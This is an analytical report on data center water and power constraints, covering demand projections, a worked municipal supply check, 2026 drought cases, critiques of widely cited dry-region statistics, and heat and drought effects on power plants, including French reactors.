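If WUE stays at its 2024 level, data centers will need 697 to 1,451 MGD of new capacity by 2030, depending on how fast computing grows. New York City uses about 1,000 MGD on an average day. If WUE falls by 5% a year, the range is 431 to 972 MGD. In the optimistic case, where WUE falls by 10% a year, the range is 227 to 604 MGD.

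The choice of peaking factor matters as much as these scenarios, because the result is proportional to it. A factor of 3 would lower the baseline range to 465–967 MGD, and a factor of 6.5 would raise it to 1,007–2,096 MGD. The researchers also keep the factor at 4.5 while WUE falls, although operators often lower WUE by evaporating water only in hot weather, which raises the factor. In the optimistic case, WUE falls by 47% over six years. If the factor rose to 8.5 over the same period, peak water demand per kilowatt of computing would not fall. Sites that stop using evaporation altogether have the opposite effect, because their water demand has almost no peak.

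The baseline looks too high for the amount of water cooling physically takes. It equals about 22 MGD per gigawatt of average computing load, or about 15 MGD per gigawatt at full load if the computers average 70% of full load. A site takes in roughly that much if it runs chillers and releases all its heat through cooling towers. The baseline would therefore be enough for nearly every data center in the country to cool itself this way at full load, but many don't evaporate water at all. In Loudoun County, Virginia, where most data centers use dry cooling, the measured peak in 2024 was 10.9 MGD for about 4,000 MW of computing, or 2.7 MGD per gigawatt.

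The optimistic case comes to about 8 MGD per gigawatt in 2030 by the same calculation, which matches what Meta has reserved for a one-gigawatt campus in Indiana. It is the better guide to new AI sites, though it too measures reserved capacity rather than water used. A national total of peaks also doesn't show whether a particular town can meet its own peak, because one town can't use another's spare capacity without a pipeline between them.

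### The supply check, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to build a cluster with 500 MW of IT power in a hypothetical city of 130,000 people. The cluster would use dry coolers with evaporative assist and consume an average of 1 million gallons of water per day (MGD). The city uses 20 MGD on average, so the cluster would increase annual water use by only 5%.

At full load on the hottest day, evaporation carries away nearly all the heat, and the site takes in about 6.4 MGD, of which 4.8 evaporates and 1.6 drains. The analyst should ask whether the developer based its request on full load. *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Centers* (2025), a white paper by Bessasparis, Ramirez and colleagues from the consultancy E3, cites a finding by the California utility PG&E that data centers' peak electrical load averages about 67% of their nominal capacity. At that load the site would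 need 4.3 MGD, but the city can rely on the lower number only if a contract caps the site's use.

The city's treatment plant can produce 38 million gallons per day (MGD), and existing customers use 31 MGD on their highest day. Of the 7 MGD left, the city keeps 1 for fires and breakdowns and has promised 2 to other projects. That leaves 4 MGD for the cluster, 2.4 MGD less than its peak demand. The water main that would serve the site can carry another 5 MGD, so the plant is the tighter limit.

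Most real cities have less to spare. In the latest national survey by the US Environmental Protection Agency, from 2006, systems serving 100,000 to 500,000 people had an average surplus of 3.86 million gallons per day (MGD), and those serving 10,000 to 50,000 had 0.84 MGD, before subtracting reserves and capacity already promised. Han and colleagues argue that margins are probably no wider now, because utilities tend to expand only as population grows. They estimate that evaporative cooling for even 100 MW of computing needs 0.5 to 2.5 MGD of capacity outside very hot climates.

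Storage tanks can cover a few hours of high demand but not a long heat wave. To cover a shortfall of 2.4 MGD for ten days, the developer would have to store 24 million gallons, enough to fill about 36 Olympic swimming pools.

The city's river and reservoir could supply 35 million gallons a day (MGD) through a summer as dry as the worst on record. Existing customers average 27 MGD in summer, and the promised projects bring that to 29. The remaining 6 MGD would cover the cluster, which averages 4 MGD in its hottest month. The monthly average is the right figure here because a reservoir evens out differences between days, whereas a treatment plant has to meet each day's demand.

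**Water rights.** A city may have water in its river that it is not allowed to take. In much of the western United States, the holder of the oldest right takes its full share before newer holders get any. Eastern states rely more on permits, which can set lower limits for dry periods. Suppose this city has an old right to 29 MGD and a newer one to 10 MGD that the state suspends when the river is low. In the drought year, the city could legally take only 29 MGD. Its other customers need all of that, so the cluster would get nothing, even though the river and reservoir could physically supply it.

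Rights and permits may also limit consumption. Data centers evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, while public water customers on average consume about 12% and return the rest, mostly through the sewers. Replacing other customers with a data center can therefore leave less water for users downstream, even if total withdrawals stay the same.

The cluster would drain 1.6 MGD into the sewers, which is within the city wastewater plant's 2 MGD of spare capacity. At four cycles of concentration, the drained water has four times the mineral concentration of the supply, so the plant's operator has to confirm that the plant can accept it.

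The last check is whose supply the utility cuts first in a drought, and by how much. For a customer with such uneven demand, the definition of the baseline matters more than the percentage cut. Suppose the utility orders large users to cut 25% from a baseline. In its hottest month, the cluster keeps 3 MGD if the baseline is its use in the same month of the previous year (4 MGD), but only 0.75 MGD if the baseline is its annual average (1 MGD).

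The project would therefore run short of treatment capacity in an ordinary hot summer and of water rights in a severe drought, but it could still go ahead. Chillers able to handle the whole load would draw about 110 MW. If the grid can supply that much extra power on a hot afternoon, the shortage only adds cost. If it can't, the operator could idle 18% of the computers and run the chillers on the power this frees. That would lose 0.5% of annual computing if done for ten days a year, and 3% if done for 60 days in a drought year. A developer that had designed the site without chillers and discovered the shortage after opening would have a much harder problem.

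### Projects that ran into supply limits

In Newton County, Georgia, a data center developer asked in 2025 for about 6 MGD, which could have used up the county's entire surplus. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the county's water authority said. The existing system could not have served the project as proposed. Families near Meta's data center in the same county also complained of trouble with their private wells, according to Fortune, but that is a separate issue.

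The request reflects a choice of cooling system more than a basic need of computing. All of Abilene's cooling loops together need about 400,000 gallons of maintenance water a year, which a 6 MGD supply would deliver in less than two hours. Project Sail, proposed for Coweta County, Georgia, would use even more, up to 9 MGD, according to WABE's *Data centers use a lot of water*. Not every request leads to a building. Bessasparis and colleagues describe developers who apply for several grid connections at once to see which comes first, and some water requests may be just as speculative.

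Meta is building a one-gigawatt campus in Lebanon, Indiana, and has signed an agreement for up to 8 MGD of water. The full amount will not be available until 2031, when the local utility expects to finish a six-year project to bring in 25 MGD for a new industrial district. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* warns that the campus may be unable to run at full capacity before then. But Meta says the campus will use no water for most of the year, so a shortage would mainly affect hot days. Chillers could cool the campus on those days if Meta had the power to run them.

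The agreement puts average use at 4 MGD, which gives a peaking factor of only 2. If a gigawatt of capacity used water at the same rate as Meta's existing US data centers, it would average no more than 1.27 MGD, and the peaking factor would be at least 6.3. Han and colleagues suspect that the contractual average is a placeholder that leaves Meta free to change its cooling design. An analyst who used that figure would overstate the site's annual water use about threefold.

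Google's project in Botetourt County, Virginia, depends more heavily on new water. The regional authority has agreed to supply 2 MGD at first and up to 8 MGD later, which would reportedly be 30 times the use of the town's largest current customer, a beverage bottler. According to county records, the increase will limit the water available to other places the authority serves, and the authority must find and develop new sources. The expansion brings that search forward by decades, and bringing a new source into service can take 20 years or more. For an evaporative design, a delay that long counts as a stop, but it applies only to the expansion. Virginia Mercury's *Amid statewide drought conditions, data centers face same restrictions* (2026) reports that Google should begin taking water in 2028.

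### What happened in the droughts of 2026

Virginia has more data centers than any other state, and in 2026 it had its driest conditions since 2002. By June, about a third of the state was in extreme drought. According to Virginia Mercury, utilities treated data centers like any other customer under drought rules. The mandatory rules in a drought emergency target inessential uses such as watering lawns, washing pavement and filling pools, so they restrict data centers little as long as officials regard cooling as essential.

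On July 21, only 28 of Virginia's 1,056 community water systems had mandatory limits on water use, covering 0.5% of the people served, while voluntary measures covered about half, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *2026 Drought Dashboard* (2026). The Washington region, which includes the largest concentration of data centers, had no mandatory limits when officials declared a drought watch in June, and its reserve reservoirs were about 99% full, according to *Drought Watch declared for metropolitan Washington region* from the Interstate Commission on the Potomac River Basin (ICPRB). In early August the Potomac was flowing at 1,740 cubic feet per second, or about 1,125 MGD, which ICPRB (2026) considered sufficient. Loudoun's data centers took in about 1% of that volume on their highest day in 2024.

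Georgia's drought was worse, at one point reaching severe to exceptional levels across the whole state, according to *Warnock Calls for Community Protections from Data Centers*, from Senator Warnock's office. Planners in metropolitan Atlanta responded by asking developers to use less water, as Bloomberg Law's *Drought-Ravaged Georgia Asks Data Centers to Cut Water Use* (2026) reports. Such a request affects the design of future sites more than the operation of existing ones.

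Corpus Christi, on the Texas coast, came much closer to cutting off large users. In the spring of 2026 the city was preparing for a water emergency in which every class of customer would have to use 25% less. The City of Corpus Christi's *What You Need to Know About A Potential Level 1 Water Emergency* sets a household allowance of 6,000 gallons a month and bases each large user's allocation on its past use. Industrial customers had been discussing a possible temporary shutoff by the city for months, according to E&E News' *Parched Corpus Christi threatens to cut off water to refineries*.

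Lee (2026), in *Corpus Christi gets reprieve from drought emergency*, reported that rain partly refilled the reservoirs in June and delayed the emergency by about nine months. Groundwater also helped. The city drilled wells so fast that rural residents began to fear for their own wells, according to DeGuzman and Clow (2026) in *Corpus Christi Started Pumping Groundwater at “Lightning Speed”*. By late October the city had eased to Stage 1, its mildest restrictions. The reservoirs stood at 40.2% of capacity at the end of November and must stay above 50% for 15 days before the city can lift the remaining limits, according to Benitez (2026) in *Local water supply hits 40.2% capacity as Stage 1 drought restrictions remain*.

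The large users at risk in Corpus Christi were refineries and petrochemical plants, not data centers, but the case is relevant because a city short of water was prepared to cut industry and households by the same percentage. Clow (2026) reported in *Corpus Christi puts large water users on notice after Prop B passes* that, after the ballot measure passed, the city told its biggest customers it was ending a program that exempted them from drought surcharges. A surcharge would hardly matter to the owner of a frontier cluster, but a 25% cut in water during a heat wave would be a serious problem if the site had no other way to cool itself.

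### Whether water will matter more than power

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* cites a forecast from E3's white paper that within five years water will be even more crucial than access to power in choosing data center sites. In their own list of siting factors, Bessasparis and colleagues call power a primary driver of cost and schedule risk. They describe water more narrowly, saying that "certain designs" need it and that it influences the choice of cooling technology.

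The forecast is probably wrong for frontier clusters, because developers can replace cooling water with electricity, while evaporative cooling saves only about 17% of a site's electricity even on a hot afternoon. The site still needs the rest of its power, however much water it has. Developers have already chosen dry cooling for Colossus 2 and most of the Stargate sites.

Han and colleagues reply that dry cooling can conceal a shortage. When a utility has no water to offer, the developer builds a data center with dry cooling, which then appears in the public record as needing almost no water. They test this on Loudoun County, where the utility had less than 30 million gallons per day (MGD) of spare treatment capacity in 2022. If all the data centers there had used evaporative cooling in 2024, they would have needed 20 to 50 MGD, possibly more than the utility could supply.

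The researchers have a point, because a utility that could spare a few million gallons on the hottest days might relieve the grid more cheaply than a new power plant. But Loudoun County attracted about 4,000 MW of computing, more than three times the IT power of Colossus 2, even though it might not have been able to cool it with water.

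## Judging figures on data centers in dry regions

News reports often state that most data centers are in dry places, and readers may conclude that water will soon limit where companies can build. An analyst judging such a figure should find out what the researchers counted, what kind of dryness they measured, and how much of the surrounding country is equally dry. Estimates of water volume need a separate check, because they can differ more than twentyfold for the same country and year.

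### Counting sites in dry places

A drought is a period drier than normal for the place, whereas water stress measures demand relative to renewable supply. Rainy Virginia can have a drought, and a desert city can have high water stress without one. A drought ends when the rain returns, but water stress lasts until demand falls or supply grows.

The Guardian compared the locations of 809 planned US data centers with federal drought data and found that 517 of them, or 64%, were in places that had been in drought over the past year, according to Mother Jones' *Most New US Data Centers Are Slated for Drought-Plagued Areas*. But more than 60% of the contiguous United States was in drought at the time, so about 485 of 809 randomly placed projects would have been too. This comparison is rough because the 64% covers a year of drought, while the 60% covers a single date. The Guardian also found a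 similar share of existing data centers in drought areas, which suggests that the 64% reflects the weather more than any new preference among developers.

Drought data cannot establish that a place has a water shortage. The Washington region's reserve reservoirs, for example, were nearly full when its drought watch began in June 2026. *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones* (James, 2026) nevertheless describes drought zones in its headline as "areas with water shortages."

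The Guardian also counted projects rather than megawatts, so a small server hall counts as much as a frontier cluster. Suppose nine 10 MW sites are in wet places and one 1,000 MW site is in a desert. The desert then has 10% of the sites but 92% of the capacity. Analysts often lack the data to correct for size. The Texas Tribune (2026) counted at least 248 planned data centers in Texas, but the companies that track them had power estimates for less than half. According to the Pacific Institute (2026), databases list anywhere from 1,479 to 4,982 data centers nationwide, and one site may withdraw 270 gallons of water a day while another withdraws 3.9 million.

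"Planned" is also loosely defined. The Water Foundation puts the number of US data centers in development at nearly 3,000, more than three times the Guardian's 809. Pew Research Center (2026) groups planned sites with those under construction and with "land banked" sites, where a developer may only be holding the land.

The most common global figure is that 43% of data centers are in areas of high water stress. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) repeats it, along with a projection of 45% by the 2050s. The figure probably comes from a study by Wu and Pisaroni, analysts at S&P Global Ratings, who used S&P's own water stress index for this decade and the 2050s. They concluded that the exposure is "currently not a material credit risk." The 43% is a share of sites, and because data centers tend to be built near cities, it should be compared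 with the share of people or industry in the same areas.

Rosa and Sangiorgio (2026), in *A quarter of all data centres are now in water-stressed areas*, compared 9,347 sites with monthly gaps between renewable water and consumption. They found that 25% of the sites are in regions with at least one month of scarcity a year, 15% in regions with five or more, and 6% in regions with nine or more. The 25% is lower than the 43% because their test is stricter. Widely used maps call stress high once demand passes 40% of supply, which still leaves most of the water in the river, while Rosa and Sangiorgio count only months in which consumption exceeds renewable supply. The 15% and 6% figures are more useful for siting, because stored water can cover one dry month but seldom five.

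Akinade and colleagues also cite another work's figure of 72% for the share of data center capacity in water-scarce areas in China, where policy steers some computing to dry inland regions. Because the figure measures capacity, large sites count for more than small ones. But they don't give the map, the threshold for "water-scarce" or the unit of capacity, so an analyst can't compare the 72% with the 43% or tell whether it reflects high demand for water or a dry climate.

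Some counts combine several hazards. *Heat waves and drought imperil data center operations, report says* (Frank, 2026) reports an estimate by the climate modeling company First Street that 54% of data centers are in areas of extreme heat or drought. If heat and drought each affected 32% of sites, independently of each other, the combined figure would also be about 54%.

| Figure | Unit | Condition | Map |
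|---|---|---|---|
| 64% of 809 planned US projects | Sites | Drought in the past year | Federal drought data |
| 43% of the world's data centers | Sites | High water stress | Probably S&P's index |
| 25% of the world's data centers | Sites | At least one month of scarcity a year | Rosa and Sangiorgio's monthly map |
| 54% of the world's data centers | Sites | Extreme heat or drought | First Street's models |
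| 72% of Chinese capacity | Capacity | "Water-scarce," undefined | Not given |

Similar fractions can also measure different things. The Water Foundation reports that two-thirds of US data center construction since 2022 has been in areas of high water stress, while the Guardian's two-thirds figure refers to areas in drought. The nonprofit Ceres reports that two-thirds of the power plants it studied are in areas of at least medium-high water stress.

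### Why estimates of water volume differ

Masanet reviewed 31 studies of data centers' water use in October 2026 and showed how far their assumptions can move a result. Most studies use some form of the equation

water = IT electricity × (WUE + PUE × *w*),

where *w* is the water that power plants use per kilowatt-hour. Masanet filled in this equation for US water consumption in 2030, using low and high values from published studies.

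| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| IT electricity, billion kWh | 295 | 612 |
| WUE, liters per kWh | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| *w*, liters per kWh | 1.11 | 7.6 |
| Total, billion liters | About 400 | About 9,700 |

The totals differ by a factor of 24. The electricity forecasts account for a factor of 2, and assumptions about cooling and power plants account for the remaining factor of 12. Power plants consume about 84% of the water in both columns, so *w* has the most influence on the total.

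Neither the high nor the low estimate is a good forecast. Evaporative cooling uses about 1.5 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of heat, so an average WUE of 2.5 would require nearly every data center to be inefficient and to remove almost all its heat by evaporation. The high value of *w* comes from power plant data collected between 1995 and 2000. The low WUE assumes a large shift to advanced liquid cooling, and the low *w* excludes hydropower.

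### How to count water at a dam

Hydropower causes much of the disagreement over *w*. Water evaporates from the reservoir behind a dam, and analysts have to decide how much of this loss to attribute to electricity.

Suppose a reservoir loses 100 million liters a year to evaporation, and the river valley lost 70 million before the dam existed. Gross accounting counts all 100 million, while net accounting counts only the 30 million the dam added. If the reservoir also provides irrigation and flood control, an analyst might assign a third of the net loss to electricity, or 10 million liters, which is a tenth of the gross figure. Choices like these explain the gap in Masanet's US example between 84 liters per kilowatt-hour (gross evaporation, all assigned to electricity) and 4.32 (net evaporation, divided equally among a reservoir's uses).

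Argonne National Laboratory uses net evaporation and divides it among a reservoir's purposes. This is the more sensible way to judge how much river water electricity consumes, but even the lower figure may overstate the effect of a new data center, because a reservoir evaporates about the same amount whether or not another customer buys its power. Readers often can't tell which method a study used. Masanet found that 85% of the studies of indirect water use did not explain their hydropower accounting.

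An analyst can also count the water that flows through a dam's turbines as a withdrawal, although it continues down the river. Masanet reports that Reig and colleagues did this in a 2020 publication, and that the resulting withdrawal figures can be more than 1,000 times the consumption figures for the same region.

### The claim of 10.4 million acre-feet

In September 2026, *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* (Amir, 2026) reported that data centers in seven states "consume" 10.4 million acre-feet of water a year, more than all the cities in California. At about 326,000 gallons per acre-foot, that is 3,400 billion gallons. All US data centers directly consume only 17 to 19 billion gallons.

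The number comes from Ceres' *Water Behind the Watts* (August 25, 2026), which covers only the water used to generate electricity. Ceres wrote that data centers in the seven states "depend on" 3.4 trillion gallons of freshwater for power. Bloomberg Law's *Data centers use more water than California cities, study says* (2026) converted the figure to acre-feet and compared it with California's urban demand of 8 million acre-feet. Amir's article then changed "use" to "consume."

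Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* describes the Ceres total as withdrawals, and a rough calculation confirms that it cannot be consumption. Akinade and colleagues put US data centers' electricity use in 2024 at 177 to 192 billion kilowatt-hours. If the seven states used half of this, the Ceres total comes to about 140 liters per kilowatt-hour. Coal, gas and nuclear plants consume less than 5 liters per kilowatt-hour. Even if all the electricity came from hydropower, which consumes 84 liters per kilowatt-hour, consumption would be well below 140.

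California accounts for almost 1.4 trillion gallons, the most of any state, because of its hydropower. Evaporation from reservoirs, which ESG Dive links to this figure, is far too small to explain it. If California's data centers use 10 to 15 billion kilowatt-hours a year, the state's total is 350 to 530 liters per kilowatt-hour. With hydropower supplying a tenth of the electricity, evaporation would add only about 8 liters per kilowatt-hour, even at the highest evaporation factor.

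Counting the water that passes through turbines would explain the number. A dam with a 100-meter fall needs about 4,000 liters to generate a kilowatt-hour, so if such dams supplied a tenth of the electricity, they would add about 400 liters per kilowatt-hour to the average. Boudreau reports that only 194 of the more than 1,400 power plants in the study reported their water use, and that Ceres used factors from the World Resources Institute for the others. That institute published Reig and colleagues' work, which counts turbine flow, so Ceres very likely counted it as water use too, at least in California. If so, water that passes through five dams is counted five times, even though a city downstream can still drink it.

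The 2 trillion gallons for the other six states are consistent with what thermal power plants withdraw, mostly for once-through cooling. Such withdrawals are a poor measure of how much water data centers take from cities, because most of the water returns to the river.

The usual source for consumption is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate that power plants nationwide consumed 211 billion gallons to supply data centers in 2023. The University of Colorado converts this to about 650,000 acre-feet, which is a sixteenth of the Ceres total, even though the Ceres total covers only seven states. ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) puts direct and indirect consumption together at less than 1% of the US total, but notes that the laboratory left out power generated at the data centers. This omission matters more now that frontier developers are building their own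 gas plants.

Even the estimate of 211 billion gallons for electricity may be too high. Harvard researchers Guidi and Dominici estimated that 472 large data centers use about 300 billion liters of water a year, three-quarters of it for electricity, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). That is about 20 billion gallons for cooling, close to the national estimates, but only about 60 billion for electricity. Different treatment of hydropower may explain much of the gap, although the Harvard study also covers fewer sites.

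The ratio of indirect to direct water use is even less reliable. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy estimates that power plants use 0.8 to 2.15 times as much water as a typical data center uses on site, depending on whether the local utility relies more on gas or nuclear power. Meta reports a ratio of more than 20. A high ratio may mean only that a company has cut its cooling water, because a site that cools without evaporation uses almost no water directly.

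### What builders' choices reveal

*Watering the New Economy*, by the water technology company Xylem, states that "Water rarely drives siting decisions." The Water Foundation agrees that developers have put cheap land and energy first. If companies with billions of dollars at stake keep choosing dry regions, water may not limit them there. But the shortage may not have arrived yet, or it may fall on other water users.

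A list of surviving projects can't show whether water limits where data centers are built, because it leaves out projects that water may have stopped. Pew removed canceled and uncertain projects before mapping the rest. A plan also doesn't commit a developer to build. Tracking projects after they are announced gives better evidence.

**Cancellations** would point to a real limit if they were more common in dry places than in wet ones with similar power supplies and politics. Local campaigns stopped 20 US projects in early 2026, fewer than 1% of those in development, but the total doesn't separate dry places from wet ones. More than 100 new campaigns started in the same three months, so cancellations may rise even if water supplies don't change. In Chile, an environmental court partly overturned a permit for a Google data center in 2024, but such a ruling can reflect the quality of an environmental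 assessment as well as a lack of water.

Redesigned projects suggest that water scarcity limits which cooling system a data center can use, but not where it can be built. Google planned a data center in Uruguay that would have used 7.6 million liters of drinking water a day. The company switched to air cooling after public opposition and the country's worst drought in seven decades. Abilene and most of the other Stargate sites also avoid evaporative cooling, so they don't need a steady supply of cooling water during a drought.

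Akinade and colleagues argue the opposite, that even the best technology can't make up for a bad location. They cite an estimate that location affects water stress about 4,900 times as much as cooling technology does. Their argument may hold for a choice between evaporative systems, but it can't hold for dry cooling, which cuts a site's cooling water use to nearly zero anywhere.

Their examples also show how a map of river flow can mislead. A 250 MW data center in Phoenix would take 43% of the available flow in a drought, and they conclude that further growth is impractical without desalination or water from another basin, but Phoenix already gets much of its water by canal from the Colorado River. At The Dalles, on the Columbia River, the same data center would cause almost no stress, but further expansion there requires an environmental review and more water from a federal reservoir.

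**Curtailments**, in which a utility cuts an operating site's water, would be the clearest sign that a delayed shortage had arrived. The US droughts of 2026 brought few mandatory limits, and none of the cases described above forced a frontier cluster to shut down. But this is only weak evidence that sites using evaporative cooling are safe, because a city can make up for a shortage for years by pumping groundwater. Falling well levels and shrinking reservoirs would give an earlier warning.

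For frontier clusters, this evidence points more to a limit on cooling design than to a limit on location. The risk of a delayed shortage is more serious for older sites that use evaporative cooling, especially where water is scarce for five months or more each year.

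## Checking whether power plants can deliver in heat waves and droughts

A dry-cooled cluster needs the most electricity on the hottest afternoons, when many power plants and lines deliver less than their rated capacity. The analyst therefore needs to check which plants would supply a site, how heat or drought affects each plant's output, and whether other plants on the grid could make up the shortfall.

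### Warm rivers

When a nuclear plant's cooling water warms up, the steam leaving the turbine condenses at a higher pressure, so the turbine extracts less work from it. The loss is small. Lempriere (2026), in *Factcheck*, reports that Michael Tadrous, a researcher at McMaster University, estimates that a 15°C rise would reduce a large reactor's output by about 6%, or 0.4% per degree. Lempriere also cites a range of 0.6% to 1% per degree. At these rates, water 5°C warmer than usual would reduce the output of a 1.3 GW reactor by 26 to 65 MW.

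Legal limits on river temperature can cost far more. Heating a cubic meter of water by 1°C takes about 4.18 megajoules, so a plant with once-through cooling warms a river by

warming in °C = heat rejected in MW ÷ (4.18 × flow in cubic meters per second).

A 1.3 GW reactor rejects about 2.6 GW of heat. That heat warms a river flowing at 500 cubic meters per second by 1.2°C, and the same river at 150 cubic meters per second by 4.1°C. Both figures assume that the heat spreads evenly through the river, so the water just downstream of the outlet warms by more.

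If regulators limit the river to 28°C downstream of the plant, the reactor's maximum output depends on the flow and temperature of the water arriving from upstream.

| River temperature above the plant | Output at 500 m³/s | Output at 150 m³/s |
|---|---|---|
| 24°C | 1.3 GW (full) | 1.25 GW |
| 26°C | 1.3 GW (full) | 0.63 GW |
| 27.5°C | 0.52 GW | 0.16 GW |
| 28°C | None | None |

Between the first and last rows, the river warms by only 4°C and the reactor's output falls from nearly full to zero. In practice, the operator would probably shut it down before output fell to 0.16 GW.

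Only eight of France's 57 reactors use once-through river cooling. Plants with cooling towers send most of their heat into the air, but they still return some warm water to the river, so temperature rules can affect them too. In EDF's *Résultats semestriels 2026* (2026), Bernard Fontana, chief executive of the French state-owned utility, said it has the technical means to cool this discharge, even enough to slightly lower the river's temperature. He cited the Civaux plant as a site that attracts little attention in hot summers although its river, the Vienne, is small.

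Because the limit is legal, a government can lift it. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, told Lempriere that authorities sometimes waive the rules in extreme heat because people need the electricity. These waivers harm fish. An analyst who counts on one is predicting a political decision.

### Low flow and low level

France's Chooz plant, on the Meuse near the Belgian border, has two reactors of about 1.5 GW each. A 1998 treaty with Belgium requires the plant to reduce output when the flow downstream falls below 22 cubic meters per second and to stop at 20, according to Argus Media's *Low Meuse flows could weigh on Chooz nuclear production* (2026).

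A difference of a few cubic meters per second in the flow of the Meuse can determine whether Chooz's 3 GW is available. The plant's cooling towers evaporate river water. At full output, it sheds about 6 GW of heat, and evaporating 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour of heat uses 9 million liters an hour, or 2.5 cubic meters per second, half of it for each reactor. If the flow reaching the plant is 23.5 cubic meters per second, running both reactors leaves 21 for Belgium, which is too little, but running one leaves 22.25, which is enough. If the flow is 21, even one reactor would reduce it to below 20, so both have to stop.

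Low river levels can last longer than heat waves, which usually pass within days, because a river may not recover until it rains. The Chooz nuclear plant accounted for 70% of the 5.8 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) that French reactors lost to environmental limits in the autumns of 2015 to 2025. In September 2020, such limits reduced output by 2.2 TWh, about what Chooz generates in a month at full output.

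If the water level is falling toward a plant's intake, the analyst can estimate how many days the plant can keep running. Suppose the pumps need the river to be at least 84 meters above sea level, and it is at 84.6 meters and falling 5 centimeters a day. The plant can run at full output for 12 days and may then have to stop. The operator gets more warning than in a heat wave but can do less in that time, because rebuilding an intake takes longer than 12 days.

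Low water on the Danube in the summer of 2026 brought Hungary's Paks plant close to a complete shutdown and affected Romania's only nuclear plant, Cernavodă, which supplies a fifth of the country's electricity. On August 3, drought had taken about 2.44 GW offline, or 40% of south-east Europe's nuclear capacity, according to data from the company Montel reported by Lempriere. France could lose 2.44 GW and still export power.

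### Gas turbines

Many frontier developers prefer gas, partly because a simple gas turbine doesn't need a river. The turbine takes in a roughly constant volume of air, and air at 40°C is about 8% less dense than air at 15°C. On a hot day, it therefore takes in a smaller mass of air and can burn less fuel. Hot air also takes more work to compress, and that work comes out of the turbine's own output.

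Manufacturers rate gas turbines at 15°C. Lempriere cites an estimate from the website Electric Insights that a gas power station has 13% less capacity at 40°C than at 20°C, or 0.65% less per degree, and is 7% less efficient. Iain Staffell, an energy researcher at Imperial College London, puts the capacity loss at about 10% per 10°C for the simple turbines that start quickly. At 40°C, a turbine rated at 100 MW would deliver about 84 MW at the first rate of loss and 75 MW at the second. Combined-cycle plants, which also use the exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine, often need cooling water.

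Grids with many gas plants have lost capacity during heat waves. On June 24, 2026, British gas plants reduced their output by 2.5 GW in record heat. During a heat wave in August 2020, California had rolling blackouts on two nights, and gas plants accounted for about 79% of the capacity lost on the first day. That share reflects both California's reliance on gas and the effect of heat on gas plants. Other failures also contributed to the blackouts.

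Britain usually has plenty of other gas plants to call on. Staffell notes that, on average, only about 40% of the gas fleet is running, so the grid operator can pay more plants to start. A cluster that relies on its own turbines has only the spares its owner has bought.

### Power lines, dams and fuel barges

Current heats a power line, and a hot line expands and sags toward the ground. Its heat output rises with the square of the current, while the heat it can lose rises roughly in proportion to the gap between its own temperature and the air's. The maximum current is therefore roughly proportional to

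√(line's maximum temperature − air temperature).

For a power line that must stay below 75°C, a rise in air temperature from 30°C to 40°C cuts capacity by 12%. Lines with a lower temperature limit lose more. A report for the UK government gives losses of up to 16% for a 10°C rise, according to Lempriere, enough to reduce a 1,500 MW connection to 1,260 MW. The calculation ignores wind, which cools the wires but often drops during a heat wave.

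Transformers can also fail in the heat. One did during the June heat wave, cutting power in Finistère, Brittany, according to Kpler's *Are French Q3-26 and Q3-27 underpriced?* (2026). If a cluster's own substation is out of service, the cluster can't draw on the national grid, even when the grid has plenty of power.

A hydroelectric dam's output in kilowatts is about 9.8 × flow × height × efficiency, with flow in cubic meters per second and height in meters. With a flow of 200, a height of 100 and an efficiency of 90%, a dam generates 176 MW. If a drought halves the flow and lowers the height to 80 meters, output falls 60% to 71 MW.

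A dam with a large reservoir can save water for the hours when demand is highest, so a dry year may reduce its annual output much more than its output in those hours. EDF expected its hydropower output for 2026 to fall by only 2 to 3% and said the dams could still reach full power when the grid needed them. But in August 2022, heat and drought roughly halved hydropower output in the Chinese province of Sichuan, which gets about 80% of its electricity from dams, and officials ordered factories to close for more than a week. To keep running, an AI cluster there would have needed either political priority over the factories or its own power supply.

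Low rivers can also delay coal deliveries. A 1 GW coal plant burns roughly 8,600 tonnes a day, assuming 40% efficiency and good coal. Barges that carry 2,500 tonnes each could deliver this in three or four trips. If shallow water forces them to sail half full, the plant needs seven trips, just as other shippers on the river also need more barges. A coal stockpile can cover the difference for weeks. Clusters that run on gas are hardly exposed to this risk because gas arrives by pipeline.

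### The French summer of 2026

About 70% of France's electricity comes from nuclear plants, most of them on rivers. Heat and drought began to limit the fleet on June 22, 2026. June 23 and 24 were the country's hottest days on record, and DW put the lost capacity at about 4.1 GW by June 24. RTL's *Canicule : pourquoi EDF a mis à l'arrêt trois réacteurs nucléaires* (2026) reports that EDF shut three reactors in less than a week, including units at Golfech on the Garonne and Bugey on the Rhône.

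EDF shut down reactors again during the next heat wave, in July. On July 12, it had three reactors shut down, at Golfech, Bugey and Chooz, and eight others running at reduced power, according to CP24's *France heatwave 2026* (2026). Lempriere counts seven reactors running at reduced power during the July heat wave, and EDF counts nine at the worst point. The number changed from day to day, so these counts may all be right.

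The economy ministry had exempted Bugey from its temperature limits on the Rhône until July 20 to keep the grid secure. Yet RTE, the national grid operator, called supply more than sufficient for the summer in its *Bilan du premier semestre 2026* (2026). The ministry probably granted the exemption because the grid needed generation near Bugey, which surplus power elsewhere in France could not fully replace.

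By the end of July, the main problem was drought. One reactor at Chooz had been offline since July 11 because the Meuse was low, and EDF planned to stop the other on August 1. It also planned to stop a reactor at Cattenom because the Moselle was low.

The greatest loss came in August. Many reports put it at 5 to 6.4 GW, but those figures are from earlier in the summer. The news agency AFP calculated the share of nuclear capacity that was unavailable, using outage data EDF has published since 2015. Multiplying that share by the fleet's installed capacity, which Energethique puts at 62,970 MW at the end of 2025, gives the loss in gigawatts.

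| Date in 2026 | Capacity unavailable | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 24 | 4.1 GW | DW |
| July 13 | 6.3 GW | EDF data cited by Live in the Future |
| August 3 | Up to 7.6 GW | 12% of the fleet, from Lempriere |
| August 9 | 9.8 GW | 15.6% of the fleet, AFP count |
| August 12 | 12.8 GW | 20.4% of the fleet, AFP count, including jellyfish |

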